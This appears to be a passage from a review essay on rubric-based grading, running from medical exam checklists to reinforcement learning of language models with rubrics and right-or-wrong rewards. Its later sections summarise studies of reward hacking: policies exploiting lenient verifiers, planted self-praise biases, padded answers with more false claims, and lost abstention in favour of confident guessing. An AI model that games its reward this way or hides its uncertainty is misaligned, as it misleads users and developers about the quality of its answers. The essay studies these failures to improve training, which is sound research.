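Read and colleagues point out that a student who fumbles through every step can earn the same ticks as one who works quickly and cleanly, so a checklist may be less able to tell students apart. Their study is small, and the raters always completed the checklist first, which may have improved the global ratings that followed. Checklists were also less affected by differences in strictness between experienced raters, which accounted for 4% of the variation in checklist scores and 16% in global scores. The consistency measure misses this advantage because it considers only how students rank. Strictness matters a great deal if an exam has a fixed pass mark and each student meets a different examiner.

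Communication is the part of the exam closest to tact, and examiners have not agreed on how to score it. *Assessing Communication Skills of Medical Students in Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCE)* (Cömert, Zill and colleagues, 2016) reviewed twelve studies of eight rating scales. The scales have between 4 and 36 items where the studies give a number, and most use grades on three to seven points instead of a yes or no. Only five of the eight are based on a stated definition of good communication. The reviewers rated the studies' methods as mostly poor, and none of the twelve studies reported the size of the measurement error. One widely used consensus statement lists seven sensible elements of a good consultation, including building a relationship, understanding the patient's perspective and reaching agreement, but an examiner still has to judge whether a relationship was built.

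The choice of score also changes how people behave. Mahmoud cites a study by McIlroy and colleagues in which students who expected a checklist did better on the checklist and worse on the broader ratings, while students who expected the broader ratings did the opposite. Those expecting a checklist gathered information through a string of closed questions. The others asked more open questions and paid more attention to their relationship with the patient. The students could evidently do both, and chose the approach the examiner would reward.

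### What checklists have going for them

With a published list, students know what to aim for, are all held to the same template, and can see where their grades came from. Teachers can also give them feedback with little effort. Mahmoud adds that a broad rating would be harder to defend if a student challenged it after an important exam. These are strong reasons when a grade can decide a career, and a student who fails is entitled to a better explanation than an examiner's feeling about them.

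Checklists also leave less room for favouritism. Read and colleagues warn that global ratings could reflect a student's age, appearance or gender, although they did not test for this. The gap Brown found between managers' ratings of men and women shows that the worry is reasonable. But a grader using a checklist still has to decide whether each item is present, and Sadler sees little reason to expect small judgements to escape all the biases that affect large ones.

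The claim about feedback is weaker than it sounds. If two markers agree on the grade but disagree on the criterion scores, as Sadler reports, then students should trust the detailed part of the feedback least.

Psychologists have found that a formula combining a few measurements can predict some outcomes as well as experts can, or better, sometimes even with equal or random weights. Sadler responds that this research had real outcomes to check the formula against, while essay grading has none. By that reasoning, checklists might still be justified where outcomes can eventually be measured. Medical schools, for instance, could test whether checklist scores or broader ratings better predict how patients fare years later. Mahmoud cites a finding by van der Vleuten that broader ratings better predict later performance.

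Examiners can also compromise between checklists and broader ratings. Mahmoud describes work by Pell and colleagues in which grouping related checklist items into rating scales made an exam more reliable. Mahmoud recommends checklists for completeness and broader ratings for softer skills, and advises against adding checklist items for empathy.

### The rules for writing AI rubrics

AI developers have mostly done the opposite and tried to express everything as checklist items. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), which tests language models on professional questions in law and finance, states the rules for such items clearly. The company Scale AI recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and 10, with negative weights for things a good answer should not do. The criteria must not overlap, and together they should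 cover every aspect of a perfect response. Each must be correct, test one thing and contain all the information a grader needs. Each must also be objective, meaning that it is true or false and that most readers would agree on which.

Following such rules does not guarantee agreement, because people can approve a criterion and still disagree about whether an answer meets it. Akyürek and colleagues asked other experts whether the criteria were accurate, relevant and well constructed, and the experts approved 93.9% of them. Agreement was much lower when two experts used the criteria to grade answers to 101 tasks, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.589, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The better model judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

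The rules do allow for some qualities that are hard to grade, by substituting related behavior that a grader can check. *PRBench* has a category of criteria for handling uncertainty, which covers highlighting assumptions, asking clarifying questions and setting out alternative scenarios. These habits are valuable, and a grader can look for them in a single answer. But they are not the same as calibration, because a model could list its assumptions every time and still be far too sure of its conclusions.

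*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rubrics, with instructions to avoid vague descriptions. The prompt gives "the response must be accurate" as an example of a vague criterion and "The response should list exactly three examples" as a good one. A judge who doesn't know the right answer cannot apply the accuracy criterion, but a reply could meet the other one with three wrong examples. To guard against this, the prompt also includes an instruction to put the correct facts in the criteria, which works as long as the model writing the rubric gets those facts right.

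*GIM* advises replacing "easy to read" with "Uses a bullet-point list". It also bars any question that depends on opinion or interpretation, so a whole type of request can disappear before anyone writes a rubric for it. Reviewers also tried the rubrics on several model judges and rewrote criteria on which the judges consistently reported low confidence. The scoring formula multiplies the score on each criterion by the judge's confidence, so an answer that fully meets a criterion gets only 0.6 points if the judge is 60% sure. *GIM* is a test, not a training method, but a developer who used this formula for training would reward the policy less for any quality that is hard to judge.

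### Taking tact through the rules

The earlier example of the patient terrified about a lump in their thyroid shows what such rules do to a quality like tact. The designers begin with the criterion "The reply is tactful," which fails because readers will disagree about what counts as tactful.

The designers then decide that a tactful reply to this patient would recognise the fear, give the news in an order the patient can bear, avoid talking down, and sound sincere. Each of these needs its own criterion, because a criterion must test only one thing. The criteria must also be objective, so they need wording that most readers would apply in the same way.

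| Part of tact | Criterion that remains | How a tactless reply could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the fear | "Says that feeling frightened is understandable" | With a stock opening sentence |
| Giving the news in a bearable order | "Says most thyroid lumps are harmless before mentioning cancer" | With one curt statistic and then a page of dangers |
| Not talking down | "Does not tell the patient to calm down" | By being condescending in other words |
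| Sounding sincere | None, because nobody can find wording that graders agree on | |

The rule against overlap causes one more loss. The rubric already gives points for saying that most lumps are harmless, so the second criterion can reward only the order of the news. If the designers consider this distinction too fine and drop the criterion, the rubric will cover only two of the four parts of tact, each through a narrow proxy.

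The result fails both halves of Sadler's test. A cold reply can satisfy every criterion. A tactful reply can miss one, for example when the patient is a nurse who says they hate being coddled and the best response is to go straight to the facts. Breaking tact into parts also ignores how the parts affect each other.

Still, rubric writers can do better than this, as an example from *GIM* shows. A doctoral student in polymer chemistry asks for a paragraph explaining a lab problem to a friend who was also offered a PhD in the subject but chose to become a coal miner. A tactful reply would address the friend as an equal. The rubric's two criteria are that the reply should avoid scientific basics and unnecessary detail, and that it should avoid needless comparisons with coal mining. Four leading models averaged 0.10 out of 1. They explained terms the friend already knew and used mining analogies.

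This rubric works because its writer foresaw the mistakes models would make with this friend and ruled them out, instead of requiring a phrase that would signal respect. The criteria aren't fully objective, since both contain the word "unnecessary" and a judge still has to use some discretion. Tact survived here partly because the writer left room for that discretion. Both criteria only forbid things, so a paragraph that said almost nothing would pass. In practice a rubric would pair them with criteria for content.

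### Criteria written by models

Experts cannot write a careful rubric for every training prompt, so developers often ask a language model to do it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured how much worse this works. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets in which people had already chosen the better answer, and kept only difficult pairs. In some, the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long, was better formatted or sounded more confident. In others, the instruction had complex requirements or one of the answers contained faulty reasoning. Human annotators wrote a rubric for each instruction without seeing the answers.

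Most ordinary preference models and model judges picked the better answer less than half the time. This is partly because the pairs were chosen for their misleading surface features, but it also shows that a model's overall judgement can't replace the expert judgement Sadler had in mind. Judges that first wrote their own rubric reached about 58%. The same judges were 27 percentage points more accurate with the human rubrics than with their own.

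The judges could therefore apply good criteria far better than they could write them. According to the researchers, models handle explicit instructions well but overlook unstated requirements. A request to explain blockchain to one's grandparents, for example, implies avoiding jargon, and a walking tour for elderly people needs places to rest. The benchmark only partly supports the claim that model-written rubrics favour surface features, because the 27-point gap covers all the difficult pairs, not just those in which the worse answer is flashy.

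The human rubrics had also been filtered for agreement. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping only criteria that had consensus and removing subjective ones. These filtered lists still predicted people's choices much better than the models' lists did. So demanding agreement need not ruin a rubric if its writers think hard about what the situation requires. The benchmark cannot show how the lists would do on pairs where one answer was better only because it was kinder.

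A quality can be missing from a rubric because nobody thought of a criterion for it, or because somebody wrote one and a later step removed it. A writer who never thought about the grandparents needs better examples or more knowledge of people. If the reviewer deleted "sounds warm" for being subjective, the designers have to change the rule for which criteria to keep. *RubricBench* can make these cases hard to tell apart, because it measures how many of the human criteria a model reproduces and treats any model criterion that matches none of them as a hallucination. If a model proposed a criterion about warmth that the human reviewer had removed, it would be counted as the model's error.

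In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and Wang's team showed a model two answers to the same prompt and asked it to improve the rubric so that the rubric could distinguish them. Among the revisions for medical prompts, the most common type, at 16.7%, required explicit statements or justifications. Changes that assessed communication or tone made up 0.5%, though another 11.7% shifted the rubric from superficial qualities towards substance. These figures cover only the revisions, so the original rubrics may already have assessed tone. The pairs of answers may also not have differed much in tone.

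The same paper unintentionally replicates Sadler's second anomaly. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also picked the better of two answers by overall judgement. When a smaller model applied the initial rubrics, its scores matched GPT-4.1's choice 66.2% of the time for pairs of weaker answers but only 40.3% for pairs of fairly strong ones. Several rounds of revision raised the latter figure to 49.2%. Ties counted as failures, and they are probably common when both answers meet most of the criteria, so the rubrics may have failed to separate the answers more often than they ranked them wrongly. Even so, GPT-4.1 often preferred an answer for reasons missing from its own rubric, much as Sadler's markers did. The problem was worst among stronger answers, which a policy will produce more often as training proceeds.

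### What the rubric leaves to the judge

Even a careful rubric leaves some decisions to the judge. The definitions in *PRBench* call for disclaimers "where necessary" and practical guidance "as needed". In the thyroid example, a rubric might say that the reply should list the symptoms that need urgent care without alarming the patient unnecessarily. One judge may decide that listing five symptoms is too alarming, while another may think it reckless to omit any of them. Neither has misread the rubric, because it doesn't specify how much alarm is acceptable. Each judge has to decide that, and a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show that they did.

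Explicit weights help because they force designers to state at least part of the trade-off. Some systems do without them. In one version of the method that Gunjal and colleagues tested, the judging model takes in the whole list of criteria and returns a single score, so the weight of each criterion depends on the model. This restores some of the flexibility that Sadler wanted from an expert, but the weighting now comes from a language model and nobody has written it down.

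Some differences between judges don't affect training. The five model judges used for *GIM* differed in leniency by up to 8.2 percentage points. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so a judge that adds the same amount to every answer's score changes nothing, just as a vet who is equally strict with every student doesn't change their ranking. But a judge that scores thorough warnings higher than calm ones does change the ranking, and the policy will learn to favor thorough warnings.

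Comparing several judges would expose some of these hidden choices, but only where the judges differ. The *GIM* judges' scores matched closely (an average correlation of 0.919), but reviewers had already rewritten the criteria wherever judges seemed unsure. Models trained on similar data may also resolve an open question in the same way, which would make their agreement look like objectivity.

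## Medical and science answers trained against rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) followed a small model at Scale AI as it trained against rubrics. They found two reasons its score could rise without its answers getting better. Sometimes the verifier gave credit for criteria the answer hadn't met. In other cases the verifier applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric left out things that matter.

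### How an answer earns its reward

Each prompt comes with criteria that have weights $w_k$. The verifier returns $g_k=1$ if criterion $k$ is true of the answer and $g_k=0$ if it isn't. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and an answer earns those points by avoiding the fault:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Gunjal and colleagues published, for example, a rubric for a question that asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table scores two invented answers.

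| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Points for the short answer | Points for the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shows the steps leading to 780 mEq | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Says what the test result indicates | 2 | 0 | 2 |
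| Fails to mention the risk of overcorrection | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 21/23 = 0.91 | 23/23 = 1.00 |

The long answer adds two sentences. One explains the test result and earns the missing two points. The other recommends giving calcium through the same drip, which can make solid particles form in the line. No criterion mentions calcium, so the more dangerous answer gets full marks. Training would then make the sentence about calcium more likely along with the rest of the answer, as with the curt phrases in the thyroid example.

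### When the verifier gives credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection written by language models. In each domain, they did two runs that differed only in the verifier. One used GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and more expensive.

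A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers with the same rubrics. The researchers used the panel's verdicts only for evaluation, so the policy could not adapt to them. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both domains.

Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the verifier had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better under the weak verifier in medicine, where their shares also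 began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

A rising share doesn't by itself prove that the policy was getting better at exploiting the verifier, because once real improvement slows, the verifier's ordinary mistakes will make up more of the apparent new gains. But in the weak medical run, the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts also declined, rising from 0.25 to about 0.38 and then slipping to 0.36, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end.

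HealthBench, an outside test, showed the same pattern. OpenAI built it from 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for them. The median conversation has 11 criteria, and points for good behaviour can make up for faults (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). Weights run from −10 to +10 (*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, 2026). In an example from Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of the test, a response gains 6 points for addressing a patient's fear of needles and loses 8 for fabricating clinical information.

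The untrained model scored 21.4% on a sample of 1,000 HealthBench conversations. Trained with the weak verifier, it reached 29.3% after 200 steps and then fell to 27.7%. Trained with the strong verifier, it reached 31.9% and finished at 31.6%.

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. In 36% of cases, the verifier credited an answer that met only part of the criterion, such as one that gave two symptoms when three were required. In 35% it credited something the answer had only implied, and in 29% it accepted a statement that was on topic but didn't make the required claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in almost the same proportions. *MetaRubric* reports a similar fault in other medical tasks, where judges gave high scores to answers that lacked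 the required information, and calls it "vacuous credit".

Verifiers can also have biases unrelated to the criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted such biases in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. With an ordinary judge, training raised a small model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When they added a bonus for answers that praised themselves, the score fell to 36.1.

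The policy exploited a bias sooner if the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. On an instruction-following task, certain favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers, and the policy began exploiting them after about 116 steps. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, and the policy took about 478 steps to begin exploiting it. The covariance rule from the thyroid example would predict this order.

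### A warning sign that needs no outside judge

Asking three leading models about every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each prompt. They then calculated how probable the same policy would find each answer with the rubric in view and without it. The average difference in log-probability per token is the self-internalization gap:

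$$\Delta=\text{average of }\left(\ell_{\text{prompt only}}-\ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

The gap is normally negative because the answers are more probable when the policy is given the rubric. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it.

In all four runs, the gap had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts. Under the weak verifier, the gap came closest to zero in the middle of training and then stalled or widened again. A developer could have used this as a signal to stop training, but the training reward gave no such signal.

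The gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric, though, because it compares the policy only with a version of itself that is given that rubric. In the strong medical run, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training even though the answers had become worse in other ways.

### When the verifier is right and the answers get worse

For that run, the panel compared the trained model with the original on 500 medical prompts. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several dimensions without seeing the rubric.

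| Dimension | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The judges also rated the original model, so their ratings are evidence that training eroded some values rather than just neglecting them. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The safety figures also suggest that training substituted disclaimers for safety itself. Weighted by points, the answers met 26% of the safety-disclaimer criteria before training and 60% after, yet the judges rated the later answers as slightly less safe.

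The judges without the rubric still had instructions that favoured short, accurate answers. Their prompt listed conciseness as a dimension and scored factual correctness by the number of errors, giving a 5 for one or two errors, a 3 for three or four, and a 1 for five or more. On this scale, a much longer answer can lose points even if each claim is as likely to be true as those in a shorter one.

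The researchers' analysis of individual claims suggests that this was a large part of what happened. Among answers to the same prompt, those that satisfied more of the rubric tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.18), but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed (−0.03). These results don't support the conclusion that the model's individual claims became less reliable, though a patient who reads the whole answer still sees more false statements.

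Human experts had checked the panel's verdicts on individual criteria, using answers from older models, but nobody checked whether people would share its overall preferences. The researchers also trained only one model per setting, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary between runs. They repeated the verifier experiment with larger policies but didn't repeat this comparison. The result was milder in science, where judges without the rubric preferred the strong-verifier model to the original on 37.6% of prompts.

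Overall quality also declined less on HealthBench prompts, by 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to HealthBench's more balanced criteria. Those criteria could explain the smaller changes in rubric scores, but not the smaller drop in ratings from judges who never saw the rubric, since the model hadn't trained on HealthBench's criteria.

### Why rubrics mostly list what to include

Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from the medical rubrics. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight, and about half of the total weight was for stating particular facts. Absence criteria, which are about avoiding errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell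 from 51.6% to 49.6%.

The imbalance arises because presence criteria are easier to write. A rubric writer can list what a good answer contains, but has no comparable source for absence criteria. An answer can recommend the wrong dose, add a drug that interacts with another, cite a nonexistent study or include irrelevant material, and each of these mistakes has countless versions. A general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers all the factual errors, but the judge then has to check every claim without help from the rubric.

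Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how often expert rubrics catch errors that their writers hadn't anticipated. They planted one error at a time in medical answers and scored both versions with the same rubric. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the pairs and judged in 80% of reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet on HealthBench and two other medical tests, the most common result was no change in the score. In one example, a hundredfold overdose didn't appreciably change the score.

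HealthBench's rubrics reached only 0.599 on a scale where 1 means the original always scores higher and 0.5 is chance. They often caught errors that a rubric writer could foresee, such as telling a patient to wait when the symptoms need attention. They were much worse at catching wrong doses and numerical thresholds, even though clinicians agreed these errors matter.

HealthBench includes many criteria about faults. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that, in a large subset, 12,218 criteria describe content to avoid and 28,962 describe content to show. Adding more criteria about faults can help with errors that someone has anticipated. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each type of error they had planted, the grader caught 91% of the fabricated evidence, but it also frequently flagged real studies as fabricated.

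### Testing the explanation by changing the reward

Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers became longer and contained more errors as they met more presence criteria, but this correlation doesn't prove that the imbalance in the rubrics was the cause. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Eat Your Precision* because they changed the reward. They used the same base model and medical rubrics, and had GPT-5.4 compare each trained model with the original without seeing the rubric.

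| Reward | Wins against the original model | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric score | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence criteria | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two added criteria: everything necessary, everything correct | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Rubric score combined with a check of each sentence | 44.0% | 4,312 |
| The same, with a better test of necessity | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The original model's answers averaged 2,432 characters. After training with the ordinary rubric score, one answer to a question about an allergic cough ended with "Stay well!" and then started again, several times.

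The third and fourth rows are the most revealing, because both rewards favor answers that are necessary and correct. In the third, the verifier gives one yes-or-no verdict per criterion on the whole answer, so once an answer fails a criterion because of one error, further errors don't change that verdict. In the fourth, the verifier checks each sentence and the reward depends on the share that pass, so every failing sentence lowers the reward. The comparison is imperfect because the fourth reward also combines this share with the rubric score so that a high value of one can't make up for a very low value of the other.

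These results make it more likely that missing penalties caused the decline. However, GPT-5.4 judged the answers using the same instructions as the judges in the Scale AI study, so the best reward targeted qualities that the judge had been told to value. That reward also preserved most of the original model's factual correctness but didn't improve it. The rating was 4.90 for the original model, 3.77 after training on the ordinary rubric score and 4.81 with the best reward. Other fixes, such as the one in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), keep the same criteria but vary which ones count in each update.

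### Evidence that rubric training helps

Gunjal and colleagues had earlier reached a more favourable conclusion. Their best rubric method produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, compared with training on a judge's direct rating from 1 to 10. When they trained on HealthBench's own prompts, the score was 35.9% with rubrics that a model had written using reference answers, 34.8% with the physicians' rubrics, and 23.9% with direct ratings.

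In that study, GPT-4o-mini judged answers during training and also graded HealthBench. Mahmoud and colleagues, including Gunjal, who worked on both papers, later found it to be a weak verifier. Some of the HealthBench gain may therefore reflect the judge's leniency. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is more credible because that multiple-choice test has an answer key, but it doesn't measure whether a model adds false claims to a long answer.

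The strong-verifier run offers better evidence of real gains on HealthBench because it raised the score by about ten percentage points under a grader, GPT-4.1, that had played no part in training. More complete answers are also valuable in themselves. Inspect Evals lists 39% of HealthBench's criteria under completeness, 33% under accuracy and 8% under communication quality. Strong verification therefore improved much of what physicians had asked for, even though judges without a rubric preferred the original answers.

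One result from Gunjal and colleagues seems to count against the importance of absence criteria. Their rubrics included "pitfall" criteria about common mistakes, but the HealthBench score was 37.2% with or without them. The researchers suggest that a model writing a rubric struggles to anticipate the most important mistakes.

The wording of the pitfalls may be another reason. The rubric-writing prompt required each one to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". In the bicarbonate rubric, the pitfall is failing to mention the risk of overcorrection, so an answer avoids the penalty by saying more. A pitfall like that is a presence criterion with a negative weight, and removing such pitfalls doesn't test whether penalties for bad content would help.

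### Checkable qualities that declined anyway

Training eroded more than the qualities graders disagree about. Factual correctness declined, even though competent doctors can usually agree on whether a dose is wrong. The rating for conciseness fell more than any other, although length is even easier to check because a program can count words.

Some fairly subjective criteria fared better. Style and communication made up 11.3% of the weight in the medical rubrics, with criteria such as using "clear, jargon-free language that a layperson can understand". Judges who had the rubric found that the answers met 60% of these criteria, up from 54%. Evidently, a somewhat subjective quality can improve if the rubric rewards it, even as an objective one declines because the rubric hardly covers it.

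So a quality can drop out because it is expensive to enumerate, even when graders would agree about it. Preferring specific criteria makes this more likely, because it favours whatever a writer can name in advance. For facts, spending more can at least partly fix the problem, since a verifier can check every sentence against evidence. This would help less with tact, because graders would still disagree about it. The judges didn't rate tact, so the model may also have become colder without the experiment detecting it.

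## Honesty about uncertainty under right-or-wrong rewards

In the medical runs, factual correctness declined because the rubrics gave it little weight. Honesty about uncertainty faces a more basic obstacle, because the most common verifiable reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including an honest "I don't know".

### Why a guess always pays

Let $p$ be the chance that a model's best answer to a question is right. If the model gives that answer, its expected reward is

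$$p\times 1+(1-p)\times 0=p$$

When a model is rewarded only for correct answers, it gets 0 for saying "I don't know", the same as for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know", unless the guess is certain to be wrong, in which case both get 0.

GRPO uses these scores to update the model. Suppose the policy writes eight replies to a hard question. Four say "I don't know" and four guess, and one of the guesses is right. The average score is 0.125, so the right guess has an advantage of +0.875 and each of the other seven replies has −0.125. The advantages sum to +0.5 for the guesses and −0.5 for the abstentions. An honest "I don't know" is treated the same as a wrong guess, and it can never have a positive advantage because no reply scores below zero. If all four guesses are wrong, every reply scores 0 and the prompt doesn't push the model toward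 or away from abstaining, so the erosion of abstention comes from questions on which guesses sometimes succeed.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a grader gives only 1 or 0, and always 0 for abstaining, then abstaining is never the best response. The paper examines ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth uses a graded scale, but may still rank an abstention below a fair answer that contains invented facts. A model that admits its doubts will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that guesses, which gives developers a reason to prefer the one that guesses. RLVR uses the same kind of grade to train the model directly.

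The reward explains why confident falsehoods persist, but not where they come from. Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training would produce some even from error-free text. For example, they expect a pre-trained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once.

### Charging for wrong answers

The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty $L$ for a wrong answer and leave "I don't know" at 0. Answering then has the higher expected reward if

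$$p-(1-p)L>0,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

With $L=1$ the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 1/2, and with $L=3$ only if it is above 3/4.

| Chance of being right | Expected reward, no penalty | Expected reward, $L=1$ | Expected reward, $L=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the confidence threshold in the question itself. For a threshold $t$, the penalty for a wrong answer is $t/(1-t)$, which is the same formula solved for $L$. (Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3.) If the instructions state the threshold, a single model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. If they don't, the model has to guess which threshold applies.

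The threshold helps only if the model can tell, at least roughly, how likely it is to be right on each question. A model that is right 60% of the time but can't tell its good answers from its bad ones should answer everything when $L=1$ and nothing when $L=3$. The penalty would make it more cautious, but its abstentions wouldn't show which questions it was more likely to get wrong.

### What right-or-wrong training does to confidence

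In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics with GRPO. They tracked its confidence on the AIME 2024 problems, sampling eight answers to each. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model became almost equally sure of all its answers. Overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on a measure that counts only answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. The confidence figures appear to come from the probability the model assigns to its own text, which is not quite the same as the confidence it would state to a user.

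Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that this follows from the structure of the reward. They claim that any policy with the best possible accuracy puts all its probability on a single correct response. That claim is too strong. The reward allows this collapse but doesn't require it, because a policy that spreads its probability over several correct responses is just as accurate.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that RLVR improved calibration on most of the mathematics tests, whereas other studies found that calibration got worse. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy across groups, giving larger groups more weight. On one test set, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 70.2% and ECE fell from 33.9 to 26.3 percentage points.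 On AIME 2024, ECE barely changed and stayed above 40 points.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) help reconcile these findings in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs so that the evidence was often incomplete. On held-out questions of this kind, ordinary RLVR raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% and lowered calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, and calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

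A model would get those figures if it claimed to be 100% sure of every answer, since it got 0.37 of familiar questions and 0.46 of the others wrong. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The apparent improvement on familiar questions came from accuracy rising closer to a confidence level that was already too high. On unfamiliar questions, accuracy didn't catch up, and the added confidence made the figure worse.

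### Models that stop saying "I don't know"

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models abstain, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some leave out a necessary fact. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. A reply counts as an abstention if it withholds a direct answer, for instance by pointing out what is missing.

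The most useful comparison uses Tülu 3, whose developers published a copy of the model after each stage of training. Training the model to imitate good answers and then training it on preferences mostly raised the rate of appropriate abstention, but the RLVR stage lowered it. Questions with missing context were an exception to the early gains, because abstention on them dropped sharply during imitation. Kirichenko and colleagues found consistent results with the 70-billion-parameter version. Because they measured the same model before and after RLVR, the drop is evidence that this stage eroded a behavior the model already had.

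They also compared two models tuned for step-by-step reasoning with the ordinary models underneath them, and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. This is weaker evidence about RLVR, since both reasoning models had learned by imitating reasoning that other models wrote. When one of them had more room to reason, its accuracy rose while its abstention stayed flat or fell. The reasoning often contained expressions of doubt, but the final answer was definite anyway. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

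Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how often models declined to answer unsolvable mathematics problems, such as ones missing a key number, before and after reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at first declined 30% of the problems in one human-written set. After reinforcement learning it declined 8%, even though it was instructed to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know.

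To fix this, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for "I don't know" on those. After this training, the same model declined to answer 85% of the human-written set. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school problems and from 57% to 50% on a small competition set, and stayed at 72% on a third set. The share of unanswerable problems needed varied between models. A smaller model declined only 4% after training with the 10% mixture, and its behavior didn't change much until the share reached 30%. Another model's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% when half of its training problems were unanswerable.

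This reward still gives no credit for "I don't know" on a problem that has a solution, so it doesn't directly reward a model for admitting its own ignorance. But it can indirectly encourage the model to abstain on problems it is unlikely to solve. If the model thinks a problem has a chance $q$ of being unanswerable, and would solve it with chance $p$ if it is answerable, abstaining has the higher expected reward when $q>(1-q)p$. At $q=0.1$, this holds when $p$ is below about 11%.

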